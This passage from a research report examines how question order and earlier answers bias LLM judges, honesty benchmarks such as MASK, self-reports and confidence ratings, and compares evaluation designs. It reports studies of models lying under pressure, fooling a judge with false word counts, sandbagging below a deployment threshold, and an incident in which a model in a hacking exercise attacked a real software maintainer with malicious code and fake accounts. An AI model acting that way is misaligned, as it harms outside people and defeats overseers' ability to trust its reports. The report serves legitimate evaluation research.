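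An overall figure can also hide biases that cancel out. If a judge favors the first response on half the questions and the second on the other half, its overall measured bias is zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with chance. Yet the paper reports a significant position effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each is analyzed separately.

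The direction of the bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of the 29 questions in that study. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, swapping the order exposed 329 biased judgments by the same model. It chose the second position both times in 273 of them and the first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a small bias on MT-Bench, chose the second position both times in 794 of its 908 biased judgments. A judge that passes a test for position bias on one task may therefore fail it on another.

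A judge can show position bias even when it writes nothing before its verdict and so has no stated commitment to follow. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return a choice and its probabilities without an explanation. Jev gave a summary a probability 6.1 percentage points higher when it came second. Perplexity Decider favored the first of two jokes by 4.6 points but the second of two helpful replies by 4.4. Position had almost no effect on Clef Flash, but labels did. It favored the option labeled A for jokes and the one labeled B for summaries.

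### How a biased judge reverses a ranking

In a hypothetical example, a judge compares the answers of two models, P and Q, to 100 questions. Q's answer is clearly better on 30 questions, P's is clearly better on 20, and the two are equally good on the other 50. The judge always recognizes a clearly better answer, but when the two are equally good, it picks the first one 70% of the time.

The evaluator always puts P's answer first. P wins the 20 questions where its answer is better and 35 of the 50 where the answers are equally good, so it beats Q by 55 to 45. If Q's answers had come first, Q would have won by 65 to 35.

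| Order | P wins | Q wins |
|---|---|---|
| P first | 55 | 45 |
| Q first | 35 | 65 |
| Average | 45 | 55 |

Q is the better model, but the evaluator reports that P is. On average, the output in the first position wins 60% of the comparisons, a bias of 0.10 on Norman and colleagues' measure, which is between the values for DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A fixed order adds the bias to the share of whichever model has the favored position, so P's share rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The ranking reverses whenever the weaker model has the favored position and the bias is larger than the better model's lead over 50%, which here is 0.05. In that case, adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Eight of the 21 judges had a bias above 0.05.

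### Several ratings in one reply

Evaluators often save money by asking for several ratings at once. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each summary's coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. They interpret this as anchoring, in which an earlier rating pulls later ones towards it. In this report's terms, anchoring is an assimilation effect.

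Ratings this closely correlated contain much less information than the same number of independent ratings. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation ρ, four ratings are worth about 4 / (1 + 3ρ) independent ones. This is about 2.1 at the human correlation and 1.02 at GPT-4's, so averaging GPT-4's four ratings is little better than using one.

The high correlation does not prove that the earlier rating caused the later one. GPT-4 might base all its ratings on an overall judgment of each summary, which would make them similar even in separate conversations. A second experiment provides better evidence by moving coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.400 with expert ratings when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. The correlation was lower when coherence came later,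 but the drop was small and did not continue from third to fourth place.

### Earlier scores in the context

A judge may also see a score from an earlier round, for example when a program sends a text back for revision until it passes. To test the effect, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

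Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of Claude's ratings that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points.

It is less clear that the number itself caused the change. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the new ratings almost always began with the digit 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge may have been reacting to being told that the text had already failed. On another text, higher earlier scores did lead to somewhat higher new ones. The prompt added the attempt number along with the score, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

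The drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points when GPT-4.1 had to analyze each criterion before scoring, though the researchers tested this on only one text. Earlier verdicts also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the compliance messages. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1 corrected 11% of another model's mistakes instead of 22%. On messages that the other model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

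Favorable verdicts can raise ratings too. Agrawal and Mamidi told their judges that an earlier automated judge had given a text either the highest or the lowest rating. All three judges gave higher ratings after the favorable claim, by 0.8 to 19.1 percentage points of the scale, depending on the judge and the task.

In both experiments, the earlier score was for the same text. When a judge grades a long batch in a single conversation, the earlier scores are for other texts, and the direction of the effect is harder to predict. The judge might keep giving similar scores (assimilation), or it might score an average essay lower after an excellent one, a contrast effect like the one White and colleagues found in people's ratings. Either effect would make the scores depend on each other. If the batch lists all of one model's answers before another's, either effect could also favor one of the models.

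### Approving bad reasoning because the answer is right

A judge that reasons before grading can still check the wrong thing. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models 1,001 solutions to math problems with correct final answers but flawed reasoning. To create the flaws, the researchers removed a necessary fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted a step, or had another model write a circular argument. They prompted each judge to analyze the solution step by step and then grade it from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work.

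Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, the models detected a fault at least 97.4% of the time. But when only the reasoning was wrong, they gave full marks to between 16.6% (Claude Fable 5) and 74.8% (OpenAI's o1) of the solutions.

In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the correct distance between the stops, 25 miles, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing step but inferred that the student had done the subtraction "internally".

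Sun and colleagues call this "answer confirmation bias". Judges often solved the problem themselves, saw that their answer matched the student's, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps. The judge's solution then acts as an early commitment that biases how it reads the student's work.

To test whether the answer influenced the verdict, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to the final answer. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed. The flaw was present both times, but it alone had not led the models to reject these solutions. Changing the verdict was not itself a mistake, since a good grader should also reject a wrong answer.

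The judges may have reached their verdicts while reasoning rather than beforehand. In one of them, GPT-oss-20B, a probe tracked whether the model's internal state represented the solution as valid. For flawed solutions that the model later approved, the probe's estimate started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. The judge therefore moved towards the wrong verdict as it reasoned, which is the reverse of the early commitment in tool choice.

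People did better than most of the models. Among 195 participants, accuracy was 80.8% when solving problems and 74.5% when grading flawed solutions with correct answers. But they worked only on the easier problems, and they too were close to chance when a step was missing. Graders can reasonably disagree about how many steps a solution must show, and the prompt mentions logical leaps without giving an example of a missing step. The failures on shuffled solutions are harder to excuse, because the prompt includes an example of a shuffled solution that receives only 1 point.

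The reference solutions that helped GPT-4 reject wrong answers may be little help in catching flawed solutions that reach the right answer, since those answers still match the reference. If an evaluator uses such a judge to grade reasoning, the score may mostly reflect how often the final answers are correct.

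## How do order and commitment distort measurements of honesty?

A model is honest if what it says matches what it believes, and accurate if what it believes is true. A tester needs only an answer key to measure accuracy, but measuring honesty requires two answers from the model, one that shows what it believes and one that it gives when it has a reason to say something else. If both answers come from the same conversation, the first can influence the second.

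### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. The model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A model that believes a common myth and repeats it is therefore honest but inaccurate.

Developers have often confused honesty with accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information. A model can do better on such a test just by learning more facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

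Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief behaviorally, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

### Scoring one item

MASK has 1,500 items, each built around a proposition with a known answer. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true, since the rate was 11.4%. Suppose that the pressure prompt for this item (invented here) asks the model to write a press statement for a politician who boasts of having almost ended poverty. The scoring then works as follows:

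1. The model writes the press statement, which puts the 2020 poverty rate below 5%.
2. Without mentioning the politician, the testers ask the model three times whether the rate was above 5%. It says yes each time. Because this is a yes/no proposition, they also ask two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
3. An LLM judge converts the replies into values of the proposition. Here S is "not above 5%" and B is "above 5%".
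4. A program compares the values. S differs from B, so the model lied. B matches T, so the model is accurate.

If the press statement avoids the question, the item counts as evasive rather than a lie. If the answers in the second step conflict, the model has no clear belief, and the item does not count as a lie either. Human labels for 150 examples led to the same result as the automated scoring in 86.4% of cases.

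Lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Both questions in one conversation

Now suppose the tester asks for the press statement and then, in the next message, asks what the poverty rate really was. The false statement is now in the context, and the model may repeat it, which would be an assimilation effect. If it does, S would equal B, so the program would count the model as honest. B would also differ from T, so the program would count the model as inaccurate and treat the lie as a gap in the model's knowledge.

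Asking for the belief first causes a different problem. A model that has just answered that the rate was above 5% may be less likely to write a press statement that contradicts this. The lie rate would really be lower in that conversation, but it would not reliably predict how often the model lies for a politician who never asks for its belief first.

The consistency check would also lose its value. If a model has no idea whether a proposition is true and guesses independently each time, five yes/no answers will all agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. If the five questions come in one conversation and the model sticks to its first guess, the answers will always agree, and the tester would mistake the guess for a belief.

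However, a fresh context does not suit every item. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK's six types of pressure prompt. In one type, the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. These items have no separate belief questions because the model can know the facts only from the context. Two other types deliberately put a falsehood in the context. "Continuations" ask the model to keep writing a draft that contains falsehoods, and "Doubling Down" tests whether it stands by a falsehood it has already told.

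### Why would a model repeat a falsehood?

A model that stands by its earlier false claim may be deceiving the user. It may also just be continuing the text in the way that best fits what came before. Or it may have taken the claim as evidence and now treat it as true. The output can be identical in all three cases, but the explanations predict different results when a tester changes the conditions.

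| Test | Deception | Continuing its own text | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a fresh context | States the truth | States the truth | States the truth |
| Keep the pressure and context, but attribute the claim to someone else | Still supports the claim | Supports it less often | Still supports the claim |
| Remove the pressure and invite a correction | Admits the falsehood | Admits the falsehood | Defends the claim |

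Asking the question in a fresh context is essential for measuring belief, but it can't separate the three explanations. A conversation doesn't alter what the model learned in training, so any change in belief that the conversation caused disappears when its text is removed. A correct answer in a fresh context rules out only a fourth possibility, that the model never knew the truth.

Attributing the claim to someone else removes the model's reason to stay consistent with it. Deception should still persist if the false claim serves the same purpose, and a changed belief should persist if the arguments for the claim are still in the context.

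Inviting a model to correct the record should have little effect if it believes the claim. If the model is only continuing its earlier text, it should admit the falsehood, because an admission is now the natural continuation. A deceptive model should also admit the falsehood if the pressure was its only motive. If it has another reason to deceive, it may keep defending the claim, and the tester could mistake this for sincere belief. These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model may do a little of each.

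### Asking the model whether it lied

Ren and colleagues ran a version of the third test on GPT-4o. After each response to a pressure prompt, they tried to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role, and asked whether its response was true. They did this after honest statements as well as lies, so a model that always said it had lied would not have scored well. GPT-4o's replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

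That is good evidence that the model's beliefs usually had not changed, because a model that had come to believe its press statement would have defended it. Some of the disagreements may be labeling errors, since the labels do not always match human ones. But the result does not show whether GPT-4o was being deceptive or only continuing a text. It may have written false press statements because it was playing a press officer, and stopped when the role ended.

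"Doubling Down" items keep the model in its role and ask it to confirm a lie it has already told. If consistency with earlier text were a strong extra cause of lying, one might expect these items to produce far more lies than the others. Averaged over all the models, however, no type of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. This comparison is weak because the types also differ in their facts and scenarios. A better test would use the same item with and without the earlier lie.

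When GPT-4 made false claims to support a wrong answer it had already given, it was more likely continuing from that answer than trying to deceive. The model usually rejected the same claims in a fresh context, and nobody had pressured it to deceive.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has trained a model to admit its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. The confession lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. During training, a judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it earned by cheating even if it confesses.

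Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn this second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more on the task itself. A lie in its confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but if an honest admission convinces the judge 90% of the time, honesty earns more there. Showing that it cheated is usually easier for the model than solving the task.

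In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing the required number after each sentence. In one example, a sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. The judge became worse at catching these failures as training went on, yet the model's confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate until they were nearly always right. In the same example, the model confesses that the letter broke the rule, even though the false counts are in its context.

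So training can overcome whatever influence a model's earlier claims have on it. The result is weaker evidence about why an untrained model repeats a falsehood, because the training rewards looking for failures. One finding does fit the predictions for belief. A model that wrongly thinks it has followed the instructions doesn't know it has a failure to confess, and models were more likely to leave a failure out of a confession when it came from confusion than when it was intentional.

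Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after training, using kinds of misbehavior that the training had not covered. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name the misbehavior as the reason it had failed an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure.

The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, in a test where scoring above a threshold would stop the model from being deployed. Here the confessions seemed to get worse. Testers often most want to know why a model gave wrong answers, but in most of the missed cases the model admitted giving them without clearly saying that it had done so to avoid the threshold.

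They leave open whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. This question is close to the second test in the table. A tendency to stay consistent with its own work could explain lower accuracy on its own transcripts, while higher accuracy might mean that the model has some useful access to how it produced the answer. A confession also covers only the objectives the model lists, so it can miss a problem that nobody asked about.

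### When the question changes the state

Confessions are about outputs, which a tester can check, but other self-reports are about the model's internal state. Researchers ask models to rate their confidence or feelings on a numeric scale, and Anthropic has used such ratings when assessing its models' welfare. Researchers usually add a question to the conversation and treat the number in the reply as a measurement of the model's state before the question was asked.

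In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested that assumption on eight open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They built probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so that neither could affect later turns.

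They read the probes over the model's last response before the question, and again just before the model wrote its rating. The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier reading. Even among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relationship, the earlier reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the later reading explained 13.6%.

Asking about feelings changed the state the probe was measuring. The probe's reading shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much, even though that question doesn't mention feelings. Readings from the start of consecutive replies had a correlation of 0.50 with no rating question in between, but only 0.12 with a question about feelings in between.

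In people, rating an item has effects that just looking at it does not. In these models, reading the question was enough to cause the shift, because it had already happened when the model began its answer. Asking in a fresh context would not help, since the state exists only within the conversation. A model could therefore honestly report its state at the moment it answers and still be wrong about the state the tester wanted to measure.

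Pushing a model's internal state along a probe's direction changed the self-rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But the probe for the state being rated was the best match for the rating in only 9 of the 32. The self-ratings were also associated almost as strongly with the model's ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better.

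Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later reading may partly detect the number the model is about to write, a problem Han and colleagues also found with probes for answers. This weakens the evidence that the ratings reflect feelings even after the question, but not the finding that the ratings barely track the state before the question. They used one question format and did not let the models reason first, so other ways of asking may work better.

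### Confidence before and after an answer

A confidence rating also depends on when the tester asks for it. A rating given before the answer estimates how likely the model is to get the problem right, while one given afterwards estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right, so the two can differ even if neither is biased.

Suppose a model's solutions to one kind of problem are neat 70% of the time, and neat solutions are right 90% of the time. The other 30% are messy, and messy solutions are right 30% of the time. Before answering, the model should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% confident. After answering, it should be 90% confident in a neat solution and 30% confident in a messy one, but its average confidence over many problems should still be 72%. If that average rises to 85% after the model answers while accuracy stays at 72%, the extra 13 points are unjustified, and commitment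 may have caused them.

The evidence is indirect. In 2025, Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick to an answer they can see, as expected if seeing it makes them more confident. In the 2026 study *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning made the model more confident in its leading candidate but barely more accurate. If the model was well calibrated beforehand, that small gain in accuracy would justify only an equally small average increase in confidence, though a larger increase could be justified if it had been underconfident.

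The direct test would use the same problems in two sets of fresh contexts, asking for a confidence rating before the answer in one set and after it in the other. Even then, asking for the rating first could change the answer. Martorell and Bianchi found that questions very similar to a request for a number from 0 to 100 shifted their models' states, though they did not study confidence ratings.

### Stated intentions

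Testers sometimes ask a model what it would do in a situation and then check whether it does that. If the stated intention stays in the context, the model can use it as a guide, so its behavior will match the intention more often than it otherwise would. Customers' purchases likewise matched their plans more often when they had stated those plans in the surveys that Chandon and colleagues studied.

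In an invented example, a model always says, when asked, that it would not use a forbidden shortcut. When nobody asks beforehand, it uses the shortcut in 40 of 100 runs, so the statement is right 60% of the time. When the tester asks first and leaves the reply in the conversation, the model uses the shortcut in only 15 of 100 runs. The tester would conclude that the model's statements are 85% reliable and that violations are fairly rare, but neither conclusion would hold for users who give the model the task without asking first.

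The effect could also go the other way, since Armstrong found that an earlier answer often pushed the next one away from it. If the tester asks after the behavior instead, the model can describe an intention that fits what it has already done. To avoid both problems, the tester can copy the conversation at the moment of decision, ask the question in one copy, and let the model continue the task in the other.

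### A model that attacked and called the attack harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method to investigate an incident from July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

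During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model would stop if it had better information. Long tasks exceed a model's context, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each version with simulated tools or asked it a direct question about the attack.

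With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, counting runs where it only prepared an attack. When the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

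From the answers alone, the researchers would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits of its task. If they had asked first and left the answer in the context, the model might have acted consistently with it, and the gap between its answers and its actions might not have appeared.

The gap does not prove that the model knew it was doing harm while it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the direct question may have raised a consideration that played no part in the decision to attack. The gap also depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

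The model's earlier outputs were also in the context. The summary listed the steps the model had already taken against the maintainer and what it planned to do next, so the model was continuing an attack rather than deciding whether to start one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, where the starting summaries described failed attempts at the exercise. Those runs don't measure how much having started an attack adds to a model's persistence.

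The original summaries also called the real people "personas", which presented the model's assumption as a fact to its next context. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in their experiments, so the attacks they observed did not depend on the label.

They then returned to the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence does not seem to explain this increase. Another model reviewed the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, made no difference in six, and supported a link in one.

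Mythos 5's justifications also got worse as the attack continued. One of the most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also have. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks caused it, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

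The result therefore depends on when the tester asks the question. A tester who asks at the start of the attack finds a conflict between the model's judgment and its actions. Late in the attack, the model is more likely to give an answer that fits its actions, which makes it look sincere but mistaken.

### Apparent lies and hidden lies

Comparing answers from separate contexts can make a mistake look like a lie. If a statement S counts as a lie whenever it differs from the model's belief B, GPT-4's snowballed claims were lies, but the model may only have been supporting wrong answers that it had given too early. MASK relies on prompts that give the model a reason to mislead someone and doesn't check intent for each item, so applying its scoring to ordinary questions would count many such errors as lies.

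A model can also revise its answer for a good reason, such as new evidence from the user. A question meant to measure its belief, asked in a fresh context without that evidence, will get the old answer, and the revised one will look dishonest. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claim to present new evidence.

Asking for the statement and the belief in one conversation can also make an honest model appear to lie, if a contrast effect pushes its second answer away from an honest first one. It can hide real lies as well, if the model repeats a false statement when asked what it believes. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test of 100 items, model P lies more often than model Q but is also more likely to stand by what it has said. The test would then miss a larger share of P's lies than of Q's.

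| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure | 40 | 25 |
| Lies repeated when asked for its belief | 25 | 5 |
| Lies detected | 15 | 20 |
| Honest statements contradicted by the second answer | 0 | 4 |
| Measured lie rate | 15% | 24% |

If the tester asked the belief questions separately, P's lie rate would be 40% and Q's would be 25%. In a single conversation, P appears more honest than Q because it is more consistent. The tester counts P's 25 repeated lies as false beliefs, and may therefore decide that P needs better knowledge when its real problem is dishonesty.

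## Which evaluation designs control for order, and what does each cost?

Asking for each model's belief in a separate context produced the correct ranking of models P and Q. The same step would invalidate a test of how often a model repeats its own lies, because a model can only repeat a lie that is in its context. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing a design.

### Ability in isolation or behavior in use

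A test of whether a model can recognize prime numbers measures an ability in isolation. Earlier questions can only contaminate the result, and running each item in a fresh context prevents this. A company choosing a model for customer support needs to know, for example, how the model behaves in the ninth message of a conversation that already contains the model's earlier guesses, so those guesses are part of what the company wants to measure.

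Suppose a support model solves 90% of problems that arrive complete in a fresh context, but only 75% in ordinary conversations, because it guesses early and builds on its guesses. Both figures are correct, but customers have ordinary conversations, so a test that used only fresh contexts would miss this failure and overstate how well the model works for them. Such a test can also understate performance when the conversation history contains information that helps the model.

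The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends that test conditions, including the style of interaction, resemble real use as far as is practical. Armstrong similarly warns that his method of removing carryover from a model's internal state might do harm in tasks where the model should stay consistent from turn to turn.

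An evaluation that uses opinion questions could measure at least three things: the answer when the question comes first, the average answer over all question orders, or the answer in one particular questionnaire. These can all differ, so a design that estimates one may be wrong for another.

### A fresh context for each item

Giving each item a fresh context removes all carryover between items, as long as the model has no saved memory of earlier ones. It does not remove effects within an item, such as those from the order of the options or from an answer field that comes before the reasoning.

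The usual objection to asking each question in a separate call is cost, since ten questions then need ten calls to the model instead of one. Whether putting them in one call distorts the answers depends on the system. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, one of the models that Agrawal and Mamidi used as judges, by asking it to choose between two options, either alone or with 1 to 128 other yes/no questions in the same call. The added questions changed the average probability by less than 0.0006 in every condition, even when one of them was about one of the two options. This was far within the margin of 0.02 set in advance.

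This may not hold for a chat model. Kim and Cho also tried putting all their questions in one prompt, and the order then changed the results considerably. But any evaluator can copy the method by setting a margin, asking a sample of items both ways, and using batches only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A nonsignificant difference isn't enough, because a small sample can miss a real effect.

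### Random order averages a bias without removing it

When questions have to share a context, the easiest precaution is to ask the most important one first, but this protects only one question per conversation. The Journalist's Resource lists this among pollsters' common strategies, along with asking the questions in random order.

Random order keeps a question from always having the same neighbors, but each question is still answered at some position in the sequence. In the poll about Clinton and Gore, Clinton got 50% when the question about him came first and 57% when it came second, so random order would have given an average of about 53.5%. That is a fair estimate of the average over the two orders, but it is 3.5 points too high as an estimate of what people say when they have not just been asked about Gore, and adding respondents would not reduce that error.

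A mistake in a real survey shows the same problem. *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* (Greenberg, Huff and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 1,100 Americans that accidentally included one question in two different groups of questions, each shown in random order. The question asked whether a small business should be able to refuse to serve gay and lesbian people on religious grounds. When it appeared among questions about LGBTQ rights, 38% were in favor. When it appeared among questions about refusing service to African Americans, Jews, Muslims and others, 30% were. Randomization balanced the order within each group, but each average still reflected the other questions in that group.

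When the question came first in its group, the two figures were 42% and 40%, too close to distinguish statistically. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that these may be the best unbiased estimates. (They are not perfectly clean, since respondents had heard the whole first group before they reached the second.)

An evaluator who logs the question order in every run can make the same calculation for a model. This calculation uses the data inefficiently, because with ten questions only about a tenth of the runs have a given question in first place. The evaluator also has to draw a new order for each run, because shuffling the questions once and reusing that order produces another fixed order.

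### Every order, or a balanced few

Full counterbalancing runs every order equally often, so no order is overrepresented by chance. It quickly becomes impractical as the number of questions grows. Two questions have 2 possible orders, four have 24, and ten have 3,628,800.

A balanced Latin square uses far fewer. For an even number of questions, k, it needs only k orders. Four questions, A to D, need these four:

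| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each question appears once in every position and directly follows every other question exactly once. For four questions, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so B follows A in the first order, D in the third and C in the fourth. The evaluator builds the first order by taking the first letter, the second, the last, the third and so on. Each new order moves every letter one step along the alphabet, with D going back to A. With an odd number of questions, this method does not balance which question follows which, so the evaluator also adds the reverse of every order, which makes 2k orders for k questions.

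The square also puts each question before every other one in half of the orders, which matters because language models read the whole context, not just the latest question. But four orders can't balance every combination of earlier questions. If C is affected only when both A and B come before it, the square may give that case too much or too little weight. The result is still an average over positions, so it has the same limitation as random order.

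*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a square of this kind to vary the order of ten approaches to therapy within a prompt. It ran the ten orders three times for each of 15 case descriptions, or 450 runs per model. All 16 models received the same orders, so no model could do better because it received easier ones.

Studies of people require further precautions that are unnecessary for a model given a fresh context for each task. For the human part of their grading study, Sun and colleagues divided 60 math problems into four groups and used a Latin square so that no participant saw the same problem in two different tasks. Half of the participants solved problems before grading solutions, and half did the reverse.

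### What a balanced average can hide

Counterbalancing an LLM judge that compares two responses takes only two calls, one for each order. The evaluator can average the two verdicts or count a win only when they agree. In the earlier example of a biased judge, averaging gave P 45 wins and Q 55. If the judge's two verdicts on equally good answers are independent, requiring agreement gives P 30.5 wins and Q 40.5 on average, and leaves 29 pairs undecided. Q leads by ten under both rules, but requiring agreement also shows how many verdicts depended on position. Neither rule corrects a preference for long answers or for a label such as "A". Separating the label's effect from the position's takes four calls per pair.

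Averages are even more misleading when an evaluation measures how strongly a model prefers an option. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options labeled A and B. They collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each model and swapped the labels in half of them. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, 20 under each labeling. Each option therefore received half of the choices, the same result a perfectly balanced model would produce. Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93% of the time, changing its letter when the labels changed.

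Won and colleagues call this position lock and measure it as the share of dilemmas on which a model's most common letter stays the same after the swap. A model with no preference would appear locked on about 34% of the dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas when it answered through a client with little room to reason, and on four when it could reason. The share for Opus fell from 61% in a subscription client to 39% through the API and 22% with reasoning turned on. Won and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't interpret an apparently neutral result until they have ruled out position lock, and that they should report the share of locked items with every such score.

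That is an argument for reporting more than the average, but leaving out counterbalancing would be worse. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, includes a pilot that did not meet the study's own publication standards, only to show how large the bias can be without counterbalancing.

### Changing what the model reads before it answers

Other designs leave the order of the questions alone and change the text that precedes the answer.

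The simplest design puts the reasoning field before the answer field, which takes no extra calls but more output tokens. This keeps a stated answer from shaping the reasoning, although the model may still have settled on an answer internally. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open model had to say whether to walk or drive in a situation where driving was correct. Of 204 answers, 194 were wrong. With thinking turned on, 85% to 100% were still wrong, depending on the prompt. A prompt with a fixed format and an early "Action" slot produced only wrong answers, with or without thinking. This is weak evidence against the slot, because each percentage comes from 20 runs and two other prompts also produced only wrong answers without thinking. The model may also have misunderstood the question rather than committed too early, in which case changing the field order would not help.

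Hiding a model's earlier answer removes its stated commitment but keeps the rest of the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's first answer with "xx" before asking it to decide again. Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in 32.5% of cases when its answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. In a baseline condition, the answer is hidden and the model gets no advice. Any changes there come from random sampling and small differences in the prompt, so they show how much switching to expect when the model has no new reason to switch.

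One drawback is that the prompt has to explain the "xx", which makes it unlike an ordinary conversation. The earlier question also remains visible, and in longer conversations the user's later messages may refer to the missing answer.

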